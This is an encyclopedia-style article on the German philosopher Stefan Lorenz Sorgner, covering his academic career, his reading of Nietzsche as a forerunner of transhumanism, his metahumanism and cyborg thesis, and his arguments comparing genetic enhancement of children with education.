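# Stefan Lorenz Sorgner: career, writings and views on artificial intelligence

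## Where did Sorgner study and work?

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (born 1973) is a German philosopher who teaches at John Cabot University in Rome. He writes about Friedrich Nietzsche, the philosophy of music and art, and the ethics of new technologies, especially gene technology and the use of digital data. Much of this work concerns transhumanism, the view that people may, and often should, use technology to go beyond current human limits. Genetic engineering and brain implants are typical examples of such technology, and some transhumanists hope eventually to upload a mind to a computer.

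Critical posthumanism is a current in the humanities that rejects sharp divisions, such as those between mind and body or human and animal, and the special rank they give to humans. According to *JCU Professor Stefan Lorenz Sorgner on Posthuman Philosophies*, John Cabot University's summary of one of his articles, the literary theorist Ihab Hassan coined "posthumanism" in 1977, and the movement draws on French philosophers such as Gilles Deleuze and Michel Foucault. Transhumanism, by contrast, goes back to a 1951 article by the English biologist Julian Huxley and is rooted in Anglo-American thinking about evolution.

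Transhumanists use the word "posthuman" for a being whose capacities go well beyond those of present humans. Critical posthumanists usually use it for people as they already are, once we stop thinking of them as minds lodged in bodies. In John Cabot University's 2016 interview *Meet Professor Stefan Sorgner*, Sorgner said that posthumanists want a new account of the human being, while transhumanists mostly argue about ethics and politics. His own position, which he calls metahumanism, lies between the two.

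### Education

Sorgner studied at King's College London from 1994 to 1997 and earned a BA in philosophy, according to *Prof. Dr. phil. Stefan L. Sorgner*, a CV on the website of his former employer FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg. The CV is the fullest dated record of his early career. In Žarko Paić's *An interview with Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, he recalled that at King's he had to deal with analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking departments. He said he learned there to value the consistency of utilitarian writers on applied ethics, such as Peter Singer, without becoming a utilitarian.

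From 1997 to 1998 Sorgner studied at Durham, in the north of England, for an MA by thesis. This is a research degree in which the student writes one long thesis under supervision instead of taking a year of taught courses. Normally, one examiner from the university and one from outside judge the thesis. Sorgner's examiners were David E. Cooper of Durham and David Owen of Southampton, according to his John Cabot University staff page, *Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*.

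He then moved back to Germany and spent 1999 to 2003 at the University of Giessen. His CV lists no degree from there, only a research project titled "Was ist gutes Leben?" ("What is a good life?"). He was based at the University of Jena from 2003 and received his doctorate (Dr. phil.) there in 2009, with a dissertation on Nietzsche's critique of human dignity. He was also working during those six years.

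Accounts differ on who supervised the dissertation. The Erlangen CV lists Wolfgang Welsch, a philosopher at Jena, as supervisor and Gianni Vattimo, of the University of Turin, as second examiner. Sorgner called both men his "doctoral supervisors" when talking to Paić, and others have repeated the description. In the German system, a supervisor guides the work for years and normally writes the first report on it, while a second examiner may only read the finished thesis and write another report.

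However, Sorgner had already published an article on Vattimo's philosophy in 2004, and in 2008 he helped translate Vattimo's foreword to a handbook on Wagner and Nietzsche that Sorgner was co-editing. Vattimo may well have advised him informally. The CV is the better guide to the formal roles because it states each one separately. The John Cabot staff page lists both men as examiners, which is compatible with either version.

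### Posts in Germany and Austria

Sorgner started work at Jena in the same year as the doctorate. The FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg CV gives the following posts:

| Dates | Where | Post |
|---|---|---|
| April–December 2003 | Chair of Applied Ethics, Jena | Staff member and contract lecturer |
| 2004 | Chair of Applied Ethics and Ethics Centre, Jena | Research associate |
| January 2005–March 2008 | Chair of Applied Ethics, Jena | Staff member and contract lecturer |
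| April–September 2008 | Chair of Applied Ethics, Jena | Contract lecturer |
| From October 2008 | Philosophy department, Erfurt | Contract lecturer |
| From April 2009 | Centre for Philosophy, Jena | Contract lecturer |
| April 2009–April 2010 | Faculty of Medicine, Jena | Contract lecturer |
| 2010–2013 | Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine, Erlangen | Research associate |

A German "chair" (*Lehrstuhl*) is a professorship together with the staff who work under the professor, so Sorgner could work at the Chair of Applied Ethics without being its professor. A research associate (*wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*) is a salaried member of that staff, usually on a fixed-term contract. A contract lecturer (*Lehrbeauftragter*) is hired to teach a particular course, typically for one semester. The university pays a modest fee and owes nothing after the semester ends. Many contract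 lecturers have another job, and many others combine several teaching contracts.

For about two years, from April 2008 until the Erlangen job began, Sorgner seems to have worked only on teaching contracts. His CV lists nothing else for that period, and from April 2009 he apparently held three contracts at once. Such an insecure career was ordinary for German academics of his generation. The CV mentions no habilitation, the second major thesis that was long the usual qualification for a German professorship, and his only later professorship in Germany was a visiting post for one summer.

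Sorgner published a good deal on Nietzsche and the philosophy of music in these years, but apart from his philosophy contracts at Erfurt and Jena, his employers hired him for applied and medical ethics. Within sixteen months of starting at Jena he co-organised two conferences in that field, one at the Wartburg castle in May 2004 on human biotechnology as a challenge to society and another at Jena that July on eugenics and the future. He taught in a philosophy department, a social science department and a medical one. He said in the John Cabot University interview that medical students tend to expect a definite answer, and that his task was to show them there isn't always one.

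Records of Sorgner's work from 2013 to 2016 are sparse. His CV gives 2013 as the end of his Erlangen post, but the newest publications on it are also from 2013, so that may be when his contract was due to end rather than when he left. Biographical notes from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an American think tank, suggest that he left later. One used in 2014 and another posted in March 2015 with a lecture he had given in Nijmegen (IEET, 2015) both describe him as a lecturer in medical ethics at Erlangen. These notes are weaker evidence than they seem, because they match almost word for word and such notes often stay in use after the job has ended.

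Sorgner had taught at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria before John Cabot hired him, and John Cabot mentioned his Austrian teaching at the time. Both IEET notes list Klagenfurt among the places where he had taught "in recent years", but neither gives a date or job title. A reasonable guess is 2013 or 2014, since the 2014 note lists Klagenfurt and the Erlangen CV doesn't, though the CV may have left it out. The Lifeboat Foundation's longer biography, *Professor Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, also lists Ewha Womans University in Seoul, without a date.

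Sorgner's public appearances from the same period are much easier to establish than his jobs. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, he gave a TEDx talk on genetic alteration in Rome in September 2013, a plenary lecture at the World Humanities Forum in South Korea in autumn 2014 and a second TEDx talk, on perfection, in Stuttgart in October 2015.

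### John Cabot University

Sorgner's move to Rome ended this run of short contracts. John Cabot University announced his appointment in *JCU Welcomes New Professor of Philosophy and Bioethics Dr. Stefan Sorgner*, which IEET (2015) reposted in shortened form on 9 December 2015. He began teaching there in spring 2016.

John Cabot is very different from Jena or Erlangen. *John Cabot University*, an employer profile on the job site Academic Positions, describes an independent four-year liberal arts university, dating from 1972, that teaches English-speaking students from around the world. It follows the American liberal arts model, in which undergraduates take courses across many subjects before and alongside their main one. An article on longform.social adds that the university has American accreditation, small classes and students from more than 70 countries. Most of Sorgner's students are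 therefore not future philosophers. He has said that his classes mix people from many majors and that he tries to use this in discussion.

He began with two courses. One, on bioethics, covered cloning, abortion, gene patents, assisted suicide, research on great apes and other standard hard cases. The other was a new course called "Posthuman Studies: Philosophy, Technology, Media". According to the John Cabot University announcement, it would cover genetic enhancement, artificial intelligence, new media and the future of employment, and how these challenge the view of humans as disembodied minds. The reading paired N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar usually classed as a posthumanist, with Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist who defends human enhancement.

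Sorgner said he wanted the course to bring together two traditions that had developed apart, because each could learn from the other. He also thought that John Cabot "might be the first university in the world" to offer a course called "Posthuman Studies".

Other activities developed around the course. Sorgner organises a series of Posthuman Studies Workshops at the university, which reached its fifteenth edition in April 2026. John Cabot University's *JCU Hosts 15th Posthuman Studies Workshop* (2026) credits the university's president, Franco Pavoncello, with consistent support for the field since 2016. The *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, which Sorgner edits, launched at a conference on the campus in 2017. He could not easily have built any of this on a series of semester contracts. A permanent position, a supportive president and a small institution with room for a new subject probably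 mattered more than the university's prestige.

For a time Sorgner was also Chair of the Department of History and Humanities. At an American university, the chair runs the department, usually for a few years. The title appears in the publisher's author note to *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* and in the profile attached to the Paić interview, which dates from about 2022. A 2023 notice, John Cabot University's *New Essay Collection on Professor Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's Work Forthcoming*, calls him Associate Professor of Philosophy and does not mention the chair. So he held the office around 2022 and had probably given it up by late 2023, but the exact dates are not on record. He still teaches at John Cabot. A news item of 10 November 2026 on the department's page, *History and Humanities*, calls him "Philosophy Professor" and reports his guest lecture to the student philosophy club on whether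 one should want to be a vampire.

### Outside affiliations

Sorgner's biographies usually list several other titles. They vary widely in what they involve, and none is a job in the way that his post in Rome is.

The oldest of these affiliations is with the IEET, which made him a fellow in January 2012. According to the encyclopedia article *Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded it in the United States in 2004 as a nonprofit think tank that promotes ideas about how technological progress can increase freedom and happiness in democratic societies. The institute invites people whose work it finds congenial to become fellows. Those who accept support its mission, but they hold a wide range of views on technology and not all of them call themselves transhumanists. IEET's *Senior Fellows* lists both David Pearce,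 a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering by technical means, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. The fellowship is therefore some evidence of Sorgner's sympathies and circle, but little evidence of his views on any particular question. It appears to be current, since Sorgner is on the list and IEET's *News* called him a fellow in April 2024, although his entry on the list still describes him as department chair.

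He is also an academic advisor to Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association. The IEET works with Humanity+ and has similar aims, but Humanity+ is an activist organisation and the IEET is more academic. Natasha Vita-More, whom the IEET lists as executive director of Humanity+, is an IEET fellow like Sorgner. John Cabot's biographies of Sorgner don't mention his advisory role, and there is little evidence of what advice he has given.

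Sorgner co-founded and directs the Beyond Humanism Network, which links people who work on posthumanism, transhumanism and metahumanism. The directorship is evidence of organising work rather than an honour conferred by others. Sorgner co-organised meetings on these themes in Belgrade in 2009 and on the Greek island of Lesbos in 2010, and a Beyond Humanism Conference took place at John Cabot in 2017.

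Sorgner's remaining two affiliations are with universities. He is a research fellow of the Ewha Institute for the Humanities at Ewha Womans University in Seoul. The announcement of December 2015 doesn't list this title but the interview of 2016 does, so it probably dates from about then. His staff page at John Cabot still lists it. In summer 2016 he returned to the University of Jena as a visiting professor at its Ethics Centre. John Cabot University's *Philosophy Prof. Sorgner Invited as Visiting Professor at University of Jena* (2016) reported that he was to do research on gene editing with the centre's director, Nikolaus Knoepffler, with whom he had been editing books since 2005. Sorgner later became a visiting fellow of the centre, which lets a scholar take part in its work without holding a post. The John Cabot notice of 2023 lists the fellowship. The staff page omits it, though Sorgner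 still uses the title.

Sorgner also became an external member of the Center for the Study of Bioethics in Belgrade in April 2012. IEET (2017) reported a visiting professorship at the University of Lower Silesia in Poland, where he gave several talks and directed a workshop.

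## How did work on Nietzsche lead to transhumanism?

Sorgner told Paić that he discovered Nietzsche at thirteen while reading Heraclitus, the early Greek philosopher of constant change, in an edition that included passages from Nietzsche and others as commentary. By twenty he had read all of Nietzsche's major works. The applied ethics he read at King's, including Singer's work, then led him "eventually" to transhumanism.

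His publications mostly fit this story, but the shift took a long time. The list kept by FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg has nothing on transhumanism before 2009, twelve years after he left King's, and nothing on bioethics before Jena's Chair of Applied Ethics hired him in 2003. He then co-edited a volume on human biotechnology (2005, in English 2007) and another on eugenics and the future (2006). His first article on transhumanism cited his own chapter on eugenics. The job at Jena probably mattered at least as much as reading Singer.

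The account also leaves out the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, whose 1999 lecture "Rules for the Human Zoo" drew on Nietzsche to ask whether gene technology might take over some of education's work of forming people. A public quarrel with Jürgen Habermas followed. In 2000, Sorgner wrote about Nietzsche's reputation in Germany for the magazine *Philosophy Now*. He cited that piece in *Beyond Humanism* (Sorgner, 2010), where he recalled that the quarrel had shown that many German philosophers still took Nietzsche for a proto-fascist. So he knew about the dispute over Nietzsche and biotechnology well before he wrote about transhumanism.

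### *Metaphysics without Truth*

This seems to be Sorgner's first book. It came out in Munich, and Marquette University Press published a revised edition in 2007. The Erlangen list, which runs roughly from newest to oldest, gives no year for the Munich edition but puts it last, below items from 2000.

The book deals with an apparent contradiction in Nietzsche's philosophy. He says that every view of the world is an interpretation, but also that the world is will to power, meaning that everything consists of centres of force that strive to become stronger. The first claim seems to leave no reason to believe the second. Sorgner replied that calling a view an interpretation means only that it could be false, not that it is. Nietzsche can therefore offer the will to power as an interpretation that will appeal to people in a scientific age. Consistency still matters, because reason evolved as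 a tool for coping with the world, even if it cannot tell us what the world is ultimately like.

Horvath and Lovász (2025), in *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, treat this early book as the groundwork for Sorgner's later position, probably rightly. If a human being is a temporary arrangement of forces and the mind is one of its tools, there is no fixed human nature for technology to violate. A case for genetic engineering would still need much more argument.

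### Human dignity

In 2010, a year after finishing his dissertation, Sorgner published *Menschenwürde nach Nietzsche* ("Human Dignity after Nietzsche", though *nach* can also mean "according to"). The book traces how the concept of human dignity developed, and also covers Nietzsche's theory of knowledge, his account of the virtues, his politics and the overhuman. It probably grew out of the dissertation, since the subject is the same.

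Sorgner begins his argument with the very different reasons philosophers have given for thinking that humans have a special worth. Cicero pointed to reason, Pico della Mirandola in 1486 to the freedom to shape oneself, and Kant to the capacity to act on moral principles. Sorgner concluded that the dominant conceptions of dignity are products of history and should not count as binding on everyone.

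An idea can have a history and still be true, so Sorgner needs a further argument. His 2010 article, which draws on the book, adds two steps, one of which concerns the special status of humans. The older Western tradition holds that humans possess a *logos*, or reason, that separates them categorically from the rest of nature. If reason evolved like any other capacity, humans differ from other animals only by degree, and their special status loses its support.

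Sorgner's other step is to accept what he calls aletheic nihilism, the view that nobody can currently claim knowledge of the world in the sense of judgements that correspond to it. On this view, no norm is true or false a priori, and nobody can settle a moral dispute by appealing to God or nature. His example of such an appeal is a religious fundamentalist who wants to forbid gay marriage as "unnatural". People have to argue instead from such things as the consequences of a rule or the attitude behind an act.

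The point about rank is a problem for anyone who bases dignity on an immaterial soul. It is less of a problem for someone who bases dignity on the ability to suffer or to plan a life, since neither requires a sharp line between humans and animals. The point about truth also applies to Sorgner's own central norm, negative freedom, which is the absence of coercion by others. He defends this norm pragmatically, arguing that liberal democracies have worked fairly well, and he fears the cruelty of states built on stronger ideas of the public good. But a defender of dignity can also argue on pragmatic grounds.

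One passage in the book caused controversy because Sorgner compared liberal-democratic conceptions of dignity with the ideals of Hitler and Pol Pot. He made the comparison as a perspectivist, someone who holds that every judgement is made from some perspective. On that view, no one can claim that a moral ideal, liberal or totalitarian, matches a moral order that exists independently of us. This claim is about truth and does not imply that the ideals are equally good or that we have no grounds for preferring one. Sorgner never endorsed Hitler's or Pol Pot's ideals, and in 2009 he had called the eugenics of the Third Reich "morally despicable". Critics can still reasonably object to a theory that treats Hitler's ideals as terrible in their consequences but not as false.

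The Nietzsche Forum Munich held a symposium on the book in 2012. In 2014 Alber published *Umwertung der Menschenwürde* ("Transvaluation of Human Dignity"), edited by Beatrix Vogel, in which theologians, philosophers and ethicists criticised Sorgner's proposals. That is a lot of attention for a book by someone without a permanent post, but some of it came from people who already knew his work. Vogel had co-edited a 2010 collection of the Forum's lectures that included one of his.

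Sorgner returned to the subject in "Human Dignity 2.0", a 29-page article from 2013. Its subtitle, "Beyond a Rigid Version of Anthropocentrism", suggests that he wanted to keep the concept of dignity but remove the special rank it gives humans.

### The 2009 article

Meanwhile Sorgner had started a different debate. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) had discussed Nietzsche only briefly. He wrote that Nietzsche had in mind personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals, not technological transformation. Bostrom saw only "surface-level similarities" between Nietzsche and transhumanism, which he thought probably had at least as much in common with the liberal utilitarian John Stuart Mill.

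Four years later Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, replied that the similarities are fundamental. He drew most of his parallels from Bostrom's own writings:

| Subject | Nietzsche, as Sorgner reads him | Transhumanists |
|---|---|---|
| Human nature | Everything changes, including species | Human nature is a work in progress |
| Values | No values are absolute or permanent | People should revise their values as they learn |
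| Science | A scientific spirit will govern the coming age | Scientific inquiry and critical thinking are central values |
| Enhancement | Anyone who wants power has a reason to become stronger | Technology should extend human capacities |
| Perfection | Each person has a different idea of power | Each person has a different idea of perfection |
| Personal ideal | The classical ideal of a fully developed person | The well-rounded "renaissance genius" |

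Some of these are too broad to prove much. Many people since Darwin have believed that species change and that science matters, but few of them were forerunners of transhumanism. The article depends mainly on a more specific comparison between the posthuman and Nietzsche's overhuman (*Übermensch*), the being that is supposed to go beyond the human.

Sorgner reads the overhuman as a new species. On this reading, every species has fixed limits and evolution goes in jumps. A few "higher humans", such as Goethe, come close to the human limit through luck and hard work, but they cannot normally pass on their gifts. Once there are enough of them, and other conditions that Nietzsche leaves vague are met, several couples have children who belong to the next species.

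This matches the scheme of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, in which "transhumans" are transitional people who lead to a posthuman species. It differs from Bostrom's scheme, in which a posthuman has at least one central capacity far beyond what anyone can now reach without new technology, but may still be human, and someone alive today might become one. Sorgner concedes this difference, which is a large concession because he was arguing against Bostrom.

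### Max More and Michael Hauskeller

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had published the article, invited replies. Its editor, Blackford (2010), noted in *Nietzsche and European Posthumanisms* that Sorgner had left open whether Nietzsche influenced any transhumanists.

Max More led the extropians, the first large transhumanist movement, and started using the word "transhumanism" before he knew that Julian Huxley had used it. In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman* (2010), he reported that Nietzsche had directly influenced his founding essays of 1990, one of which quotes Zarathustra's call to overcome man. He also rejected Bostrom's appeal to Mill, arguing that a transhumanist can be a utilitarian but can equally follow Nietzsche and help others out of strength instead of duty. However, he dropped eternal recurrence, Nietzsche's idea that everything happens again and again in exactly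 the same way, because he found it implausible and opposed to progress.

More's testimony is the best evidence of a historical link, though it covers only his own branch of the movement.

Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, sided with Bostrom. He argued that transhumanists want to make the world better, while Nietzsche called Mill a "blockhead" and said that improving humanity was the last thing he would promise. Nietzsche wanted to overturn ordinary values such as health and happiness, which transhumanists mostly keep. Transhumanists prize the mind and think the body is replaceable, whereas the overhuman is "entirely body". Nietzsche also thought most people were too insignificant to deserve immortality.

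Sorgner replied in October 2010. On the mind, he answered that many transhumanists accept an evolutionary account of reason and that Nietzsche valued reason too, which is a fairly good reply. On immortality, he said that Nietzsche attacked only the Christian afterlife and offered eternal recurrence as a this-worldly substitute. This doesn't really meet the objection, because living the same life again is very different from living longer, and Hauskeller had quoted Nietzsche's contempt for the idea that everyone deserves to live forever.

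Sorgner did not adopt Nietzsche's political ideal, which he found unappealing. He described it as a two-class society in which a small group creates culture while everyone else does the practical work. He added that an overly libertarian transhumanism could lead to something similar if only some people had access to genetic enhancement. He preferred a politics that moves between libertarian and social democratic policies as circumstances change, with negative freedom as the constant.

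He also suspected that Bostrom's real motive had been to keep transhumanism from being linked to the Nazis through Nietzsche. He thought this aim was reasonable, but argued at length that associating Nietzsche with the Nazis was unfair. Bostrom's passage doesn't mention the Nazis, so Sorgner's suspicion remains a guess.

### Would Nietzsche have approved of genetic engineering?

In 2009 Sorgner wrote only that he could not "exclude the possibility". Hauskeller inaccurately quoted him as claiming that Nietzsche would have been in favour, but in his reply of October 2010 Sorgner came close to making that claim. He now argued that Nietzsche wanted education to bring about the overhuman, that education and genetic enhancement are "structurally analogous", and that Nietzsche would therefore probably have welcomed both.

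Sorgner put most of his effort into the analogy between educating children and altering their genes. In both cases parents decide for a child who cannot yet do so. Habermas had objected that a grown child can undo the effects of an upbringing but not those of a genetic change. Sorgner thought he was wrong on both counts. Some people born deaf can hear with an implant, and doctors had recently used gene therapy to modestly improve the vision of a man with an inherited eye disease. The effects of education can be permanent. Hardly anyone can completely unlearn their mother tongue, and Aristotle held that a settled character cannot be undone.

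These examples weaken Habermas's contrast, but they don't show that education and genetic enhancement are equally easy to reverse. Neither medical case involved undoing an enhancement that parents had chosen. The last step, from the analogy to Nietzsche, is weaker still, because two practices can be alike in how parents decide about them but differ in what Nietzsche cared about. He admired people who made something of themselves through struggle, and a gene edited before birth requires no struggle from the child.

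Elise Bohan, a historian of the movement, makes the simplest objection in a later article, *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*. Using technology to change the human condition is essential to transhumanism, and nobody has found a passage in which Nietzsche recommends it. Bohan counts at least eighteen articles and chapters on the question and attributes the number partly to Nietzsche's ambiguity, which lets readers find what they want. Bohan concludes that Nietzsche was a "weak proto-transhumanist" who matters mainly because of More. This seems about right on the historical question. Bohan is less fair to Sorgner on the overhuman, claiming that his only evidence for an evolutionary reading was a remark about education in the notebooks. Sorgner had also cited *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, in which man is a rope between animal and overhuman, and notes in which Nietzsche tried to work out a theory of evolution.

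### Is the overhuman a new species?

The Nietzsche scholar Paul Loeb, replying to Sorgner in the journal *The Agonist* in 2011, agreed that the overhuman is always a future species and never an individual. But he rejected Sorgner's view that one can keep the overhuman and drop eternal recurrence. Nietzsche conceived the two together, and on Loeb's reading recurrence makes progress worthwhile because, if everything returns, no achievement is finally lost. Sorgner answered Loeb and other critics in the same issue with a 46-page essay, "Zarathustra 2.0 and Beyond". According to Bohan, he acknowledged in it that writing style may be one of the most important differences between Nietzsche and the transhumanists.

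Manuel Knoll makes the best case against the species reading, though he agrees with Sorgner that Nietzsche was a precursor. In an article also titled *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, he points to two books from 1888 in which Nietzsche speaks for himself rather than through Zarathustra. In *The Anti-Christ*, Nietzsche writes that his question is not what should replace humanity, and that overhumans of a sort have already appeared by luck. In *Ecce Homo*, he mocks the "scholarly cattle" who suspected him of Darwinism. Knoll accepts that Nietzsche may have considered the idea of a new species in *Zarathustra*, and quotes a passage from 1874 about one species passing over into a higher one.

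The texts Knoll cites are better evidence of Nietzsche's final views than a character's speech or unpublished notes. If Knoll is right, Nietzsche's overhuman doesn't match Esfandiary's posthuman. It doesn't match Bostrom's either, because Bostrom's posthuman has capacities that no human has yet had, while Nietzsche's examples of the overhuman include Cesare Borgia. Knoll's broader point is that Nietzsche cared above all about raising humanity to a higher level and thought people should work at it deliberately. That is still a real similarity with transhumanism, but a much looser one than Sorgner claimed in 2009.

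Horvath and Lovász doubt even this much. They think Sorgner neglects *amor fati*, the love of one's fate, which asks people to accept suffering and necessity. Transhumanists want to remove as much suffering as they can. The difference is serious, but Nietzsche also demanded constant self-overcoming, so his own work contains the same tension. A transhumanist who borrows only the idea of self-overcoming is reading him selectively, but isn't simply wrong.

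### The overhuman as a source of meaning

In his 2009 article, Sorgner also complained that the transhumanists he had read never explained why they wanted posthumans to exist. He proposed an explanation from Nietzsche that doesn't depend on Nietzsche's views about species or technology. Christianity had given people's lives meaning by promising an afterlife, and Nietzsche wanted the overhuman to replace that promise with a hope for this world. People who keep trying to surpass themselves can think of themselves as ancestors of something greater.

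Sorgner suspected that the posthuman, too, can be justified only to an individual whose life it makes meaningful. He expected Bostrom to dislike this mixture of science and religion, but Max More said Sorgner's view agreed closely with his own writing from 1990.

If the posthuman is worth creating only for people who find meaning in it, as the proposal implies, transhumanists have little to say to anyone who doesn't, and no basis for calling it a goal for humanity. Sorgner could accept that more easily than most, since he distrusts any ideal that is supposed to hold for everyone. Blackford wondered whether transhumanists should try to supply a meaning for life at all, or settle for something more modest, such as making accurate predictions.

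## What do the main books argue, and what has Sorgner edited?

In most of Sorgner's books from 2016 on, Nietzsche's relation to transhumanism is one topic among several, and the main question is what transhumanism should be. The first was *Transhumanismus* (2016), an introduction that Spencer Hawkins translated as *On Transhumanism* (2020). It starts from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's 2004 claim that transhumanism is the most dangerous idea in the world. Sorgner surveys the debates about enhancement and sets out "twelve pillars" of transhumanist discussion, with the range of transhumanist views on each.

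In the book, Sorgner describes his own transhumanism as "weak". He wants more money for biotechnology research, values anaesthetics, vaccines and antibiotics, and says that constant self-overcoming improves his life. The philosopher Sven Nyholm remarked that this position doesn't sound very dangerous or controversial.

Two shorter German books followed. *Schöner neuer Mensch* (2018), whose title plays on the German title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, is about technologies that change people. *Übermensch* (2019) argues for a Nietzschean transhumanism.

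Sorgner's fullest statement of his position is *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*. It came out in November 2021, though Sorgner himself dates it 2022.

### Metahumanism

Sorgner calls the position in this book metahumanism, a term he had developed with the artist Jaime del Val. Talovic (2021), in the review *Sorgner, S. L. (2021). We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, quotes a passage in which Sorgner describes it as "non-utilitarian, non-utopian, and non-linear" and places it between posthumanism and transhumanism. He takes something from three traditions:

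| Tradition | What Sorgner keeps | What Sorgner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanism | Personal freedom; truth, goodness and beauty as guiding ideas | An immaterial reason that only humans have; values that claim to bind everyone |
| Transhumanism | Technology as a way past present limits and towards a longer healthy life | Utopias, utilitarian ethics and a single ideal of the perfect human |
| Critical posthumanism | The refusal to split mind from body or put humans in a class above animals | Opposition to every kind of hierarchy |

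On hierarchy, he argues that anyone who chooses one action over others has already ranked them.

In *Twisting transhumanism*, Rojas Cortés (2022) thinks the key to this mixture is what Sorgner calls a "twist" (*Verwindung*). Twisting a tradition means developing it further and keeping part of it, rather than overcoming it and leaving it behind. Sorgner treats Christianity this way when he says he thinks believers can give up the claim to possess the final truth and keep love as the central virtue, an idea he takes from Vattimo.

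Sorgner usually agrees with the transhumanists on practical questions such as gene editing, and he draws on posthumanism mainly for his account of what a human being is. Describing him as "between" the two is therefore a little misleading, because it suggests a midpoint.

### The cyborg thesis

Sorgner takes a cyborg to be any steered organism, whereas most people think of one as part human and part machine. The word is short for "cybernetic organism", and "cybernetic" comes from the Greek for a helmsman. In a 2022 FUTURES Podcast interview, *We Have Always Been Cyborgs w/ Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, he explained that parents steer their children from birth and "upgrade" them with language, which makes reasoning possible. He said schooling adds further upgrades and a brain implant would be another.

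The thesis extends his earlier argument against a special human dignity. He argues that if children get reason from other people, and our ancestors got the capacity for language through a genetic mutation, nobody needs a divine spark to explain either. He concludes that moral status should not depend on belonging to the human species. His example is Sandra, an orangutan whom an Argentine court recognised as a person. He thinks even a smartphone or an avatar might count as a person.

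Much of this is plausible, but it hardly needs the word "cyborg", since a trained dog is also a steered organism. We also can't use the definition to judge whether a particular implant is a good idea, and Sorgner accepts that digital technology in the body brings "serious challenges". At most, the thesis removes the objection that changing people with technology is unnatural.

### Genes and education

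Sorgner compared genetic enhancement with education in his 2010 reply to critics. Much of his argument in the cyborg book for letting parents alter their children's genes depends on this comparison.

In the podcast, Sorgner used the hypothetical example of a genetic change that could raise a child's mathematical IQ by 10 or 20 points. Parents send children to school partly to improve the same ability, and the state may remove a child from parents who refuse. In both cases parents usually act out of love. Beranek (2022), in *Transhumanism gets an upgrade*, quotes his claim that parental influence mostly leads to better results than chance. Sorgner concludes that if improving this ability is acceptable at school, it is acceptable in the clinic too. The remaining questions are whether the procedure is reliable and what side effects it has.

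The comparison also implies limits, since some kinds of upbringing amount to child abuse and Sorgner says some genetic changes could too. He discussed a case from China, where a scientist edited the embryos of couples in which one partner had HIV, hoping to make the children immune. Sorgner called this a "genetic vaccination" and pointed out that the parents had consented. But he also described the outcry that the experiment was risky and unnecessary, since people with HIV can now live fairly normal lives on medication. By Sorgner's test of reliability, the experiment should not have gone ahead.

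According to Beranek, Sorgner now answers Habermas's point about permanence by citing research on epigenetics and gene silencing to argue that some genetic changes may be reversible. Habermas also objected that parents who choose a child's genes make the child an instrument of their own plans. Sorgner still answers this objection by comparing genetic choice with upbringing.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that selecting embryos conflicts with the unconditional love that makes someone a good parent. Sorgner denies that selection shows bad character. His position is stronger here, because parents who hire a maths tutor can still love a child who fails the exam.

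The analogy seems weakest because an embryo, unlike a pupil, cannot respond. Teaching takes years, and parents and teachers have to adjust when a pupil argues, loses interest or refuses. An embryo may also pass a genetic change on to its own descendants. The claim that parents do better than chance rests on long experience of raising children, and nobody has comparable experience of editing their genes.

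### What negative freedom permits

Sorgner holds that negative freedom, or freedom from coercion, ends where another person's freedom begins. In Beranek's account, this freedom would permit sex between consenting adult siblings but not child abuse, because the abuser harms someone else.

Sorgner argues that philosophers cannot settle the moral status of a fertilised egg, so parents rather than the state should decide it. Parents could then test IVF embryos and choose among them. He said in the podcast that British law allowed a child to have three biological parents only if the mother had a severe disease. He would also let lesbian couples have a child this way, so that both women could be biologically related to the child.

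This norm limits what the state may do to parents, but it doesn't settle what parents may do to a child, who has not consented and will live with the result. Sorgner's case for enhancing children therefore depends on the comparison with education, which makes it weaker than his case for letting adults change themselves.

The comparison also threatens the norm, because schooling is compulsory. Sorgner said in the podcast that a genetic change with an appropriate goal might be a moral duty, "or maybe even" a legal one. He asked whether parents who refused a safe edit that added 30 years to a child's life would be negligent, and gave no general answer. Yet he rejected Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose the child who can expect the best life, in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, his reply to five critics of the cyborg book. One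 of his reasons was that applying the principle does violence to parents, an objection that seems to apply at least as strongly to a legal duty to enhance.

### From posthuman art to Euro-Transhumanism

In *Philosophy of Posthuman Art* (2022), Sorgner applied the idea of twisting to art. Rozzoni (2023), in *Sorgner, L.S. (2022). Philosophy of Posthuman Art*, describes ten aesthetic concepts in the book, including monsters and hybridity. One of Sorgner's examples is Eduardo Kac's "Edunia", a petunia that contains some of the artist's DNA. Sorgner also rejects Theodor Adorno's distinction between serious and popular art. He prefers Sven Helbig's music dramas to Wagner's. He thinks Helbig's offer the audience a suggestion, while Wagner's impose a doctrine. Rozzoni found the book cohesive but hard to classify, because Sorgner moves between several kinds of posthumanism.

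Sorgner co-wrote two German books published in 2023: another book titled *Transhumanismus*, with Philip von Becker, and *Homo ex Machina*, with Bernd Kleine-Gunk. *Homo ex Machina* came out in Korean in 2024.

*Euro-Transhumanism* (2026) gives Sorgner's outlook a new name and extends it to religion, politics, surrogacy and lab-grown meat. In an essay from the same year, *Faster, Higher, Further, Smarter*, he distinguishes four kinds of transhumanism: Julian Huxley's "foundational", Max More's "original", Bostrom's "classic" and his own. An Italian summary of one of his talks, *Riassunto narrativo esteso di "Religion, Politics, and Original, Classic, and Euro-Transhumanism"* (2025), lists twelve differences between the last two. Among other things, the Euro-Transhumanist:

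- seeks a longer healthy life instead of immortality
- accepts that suffering will remain part of life
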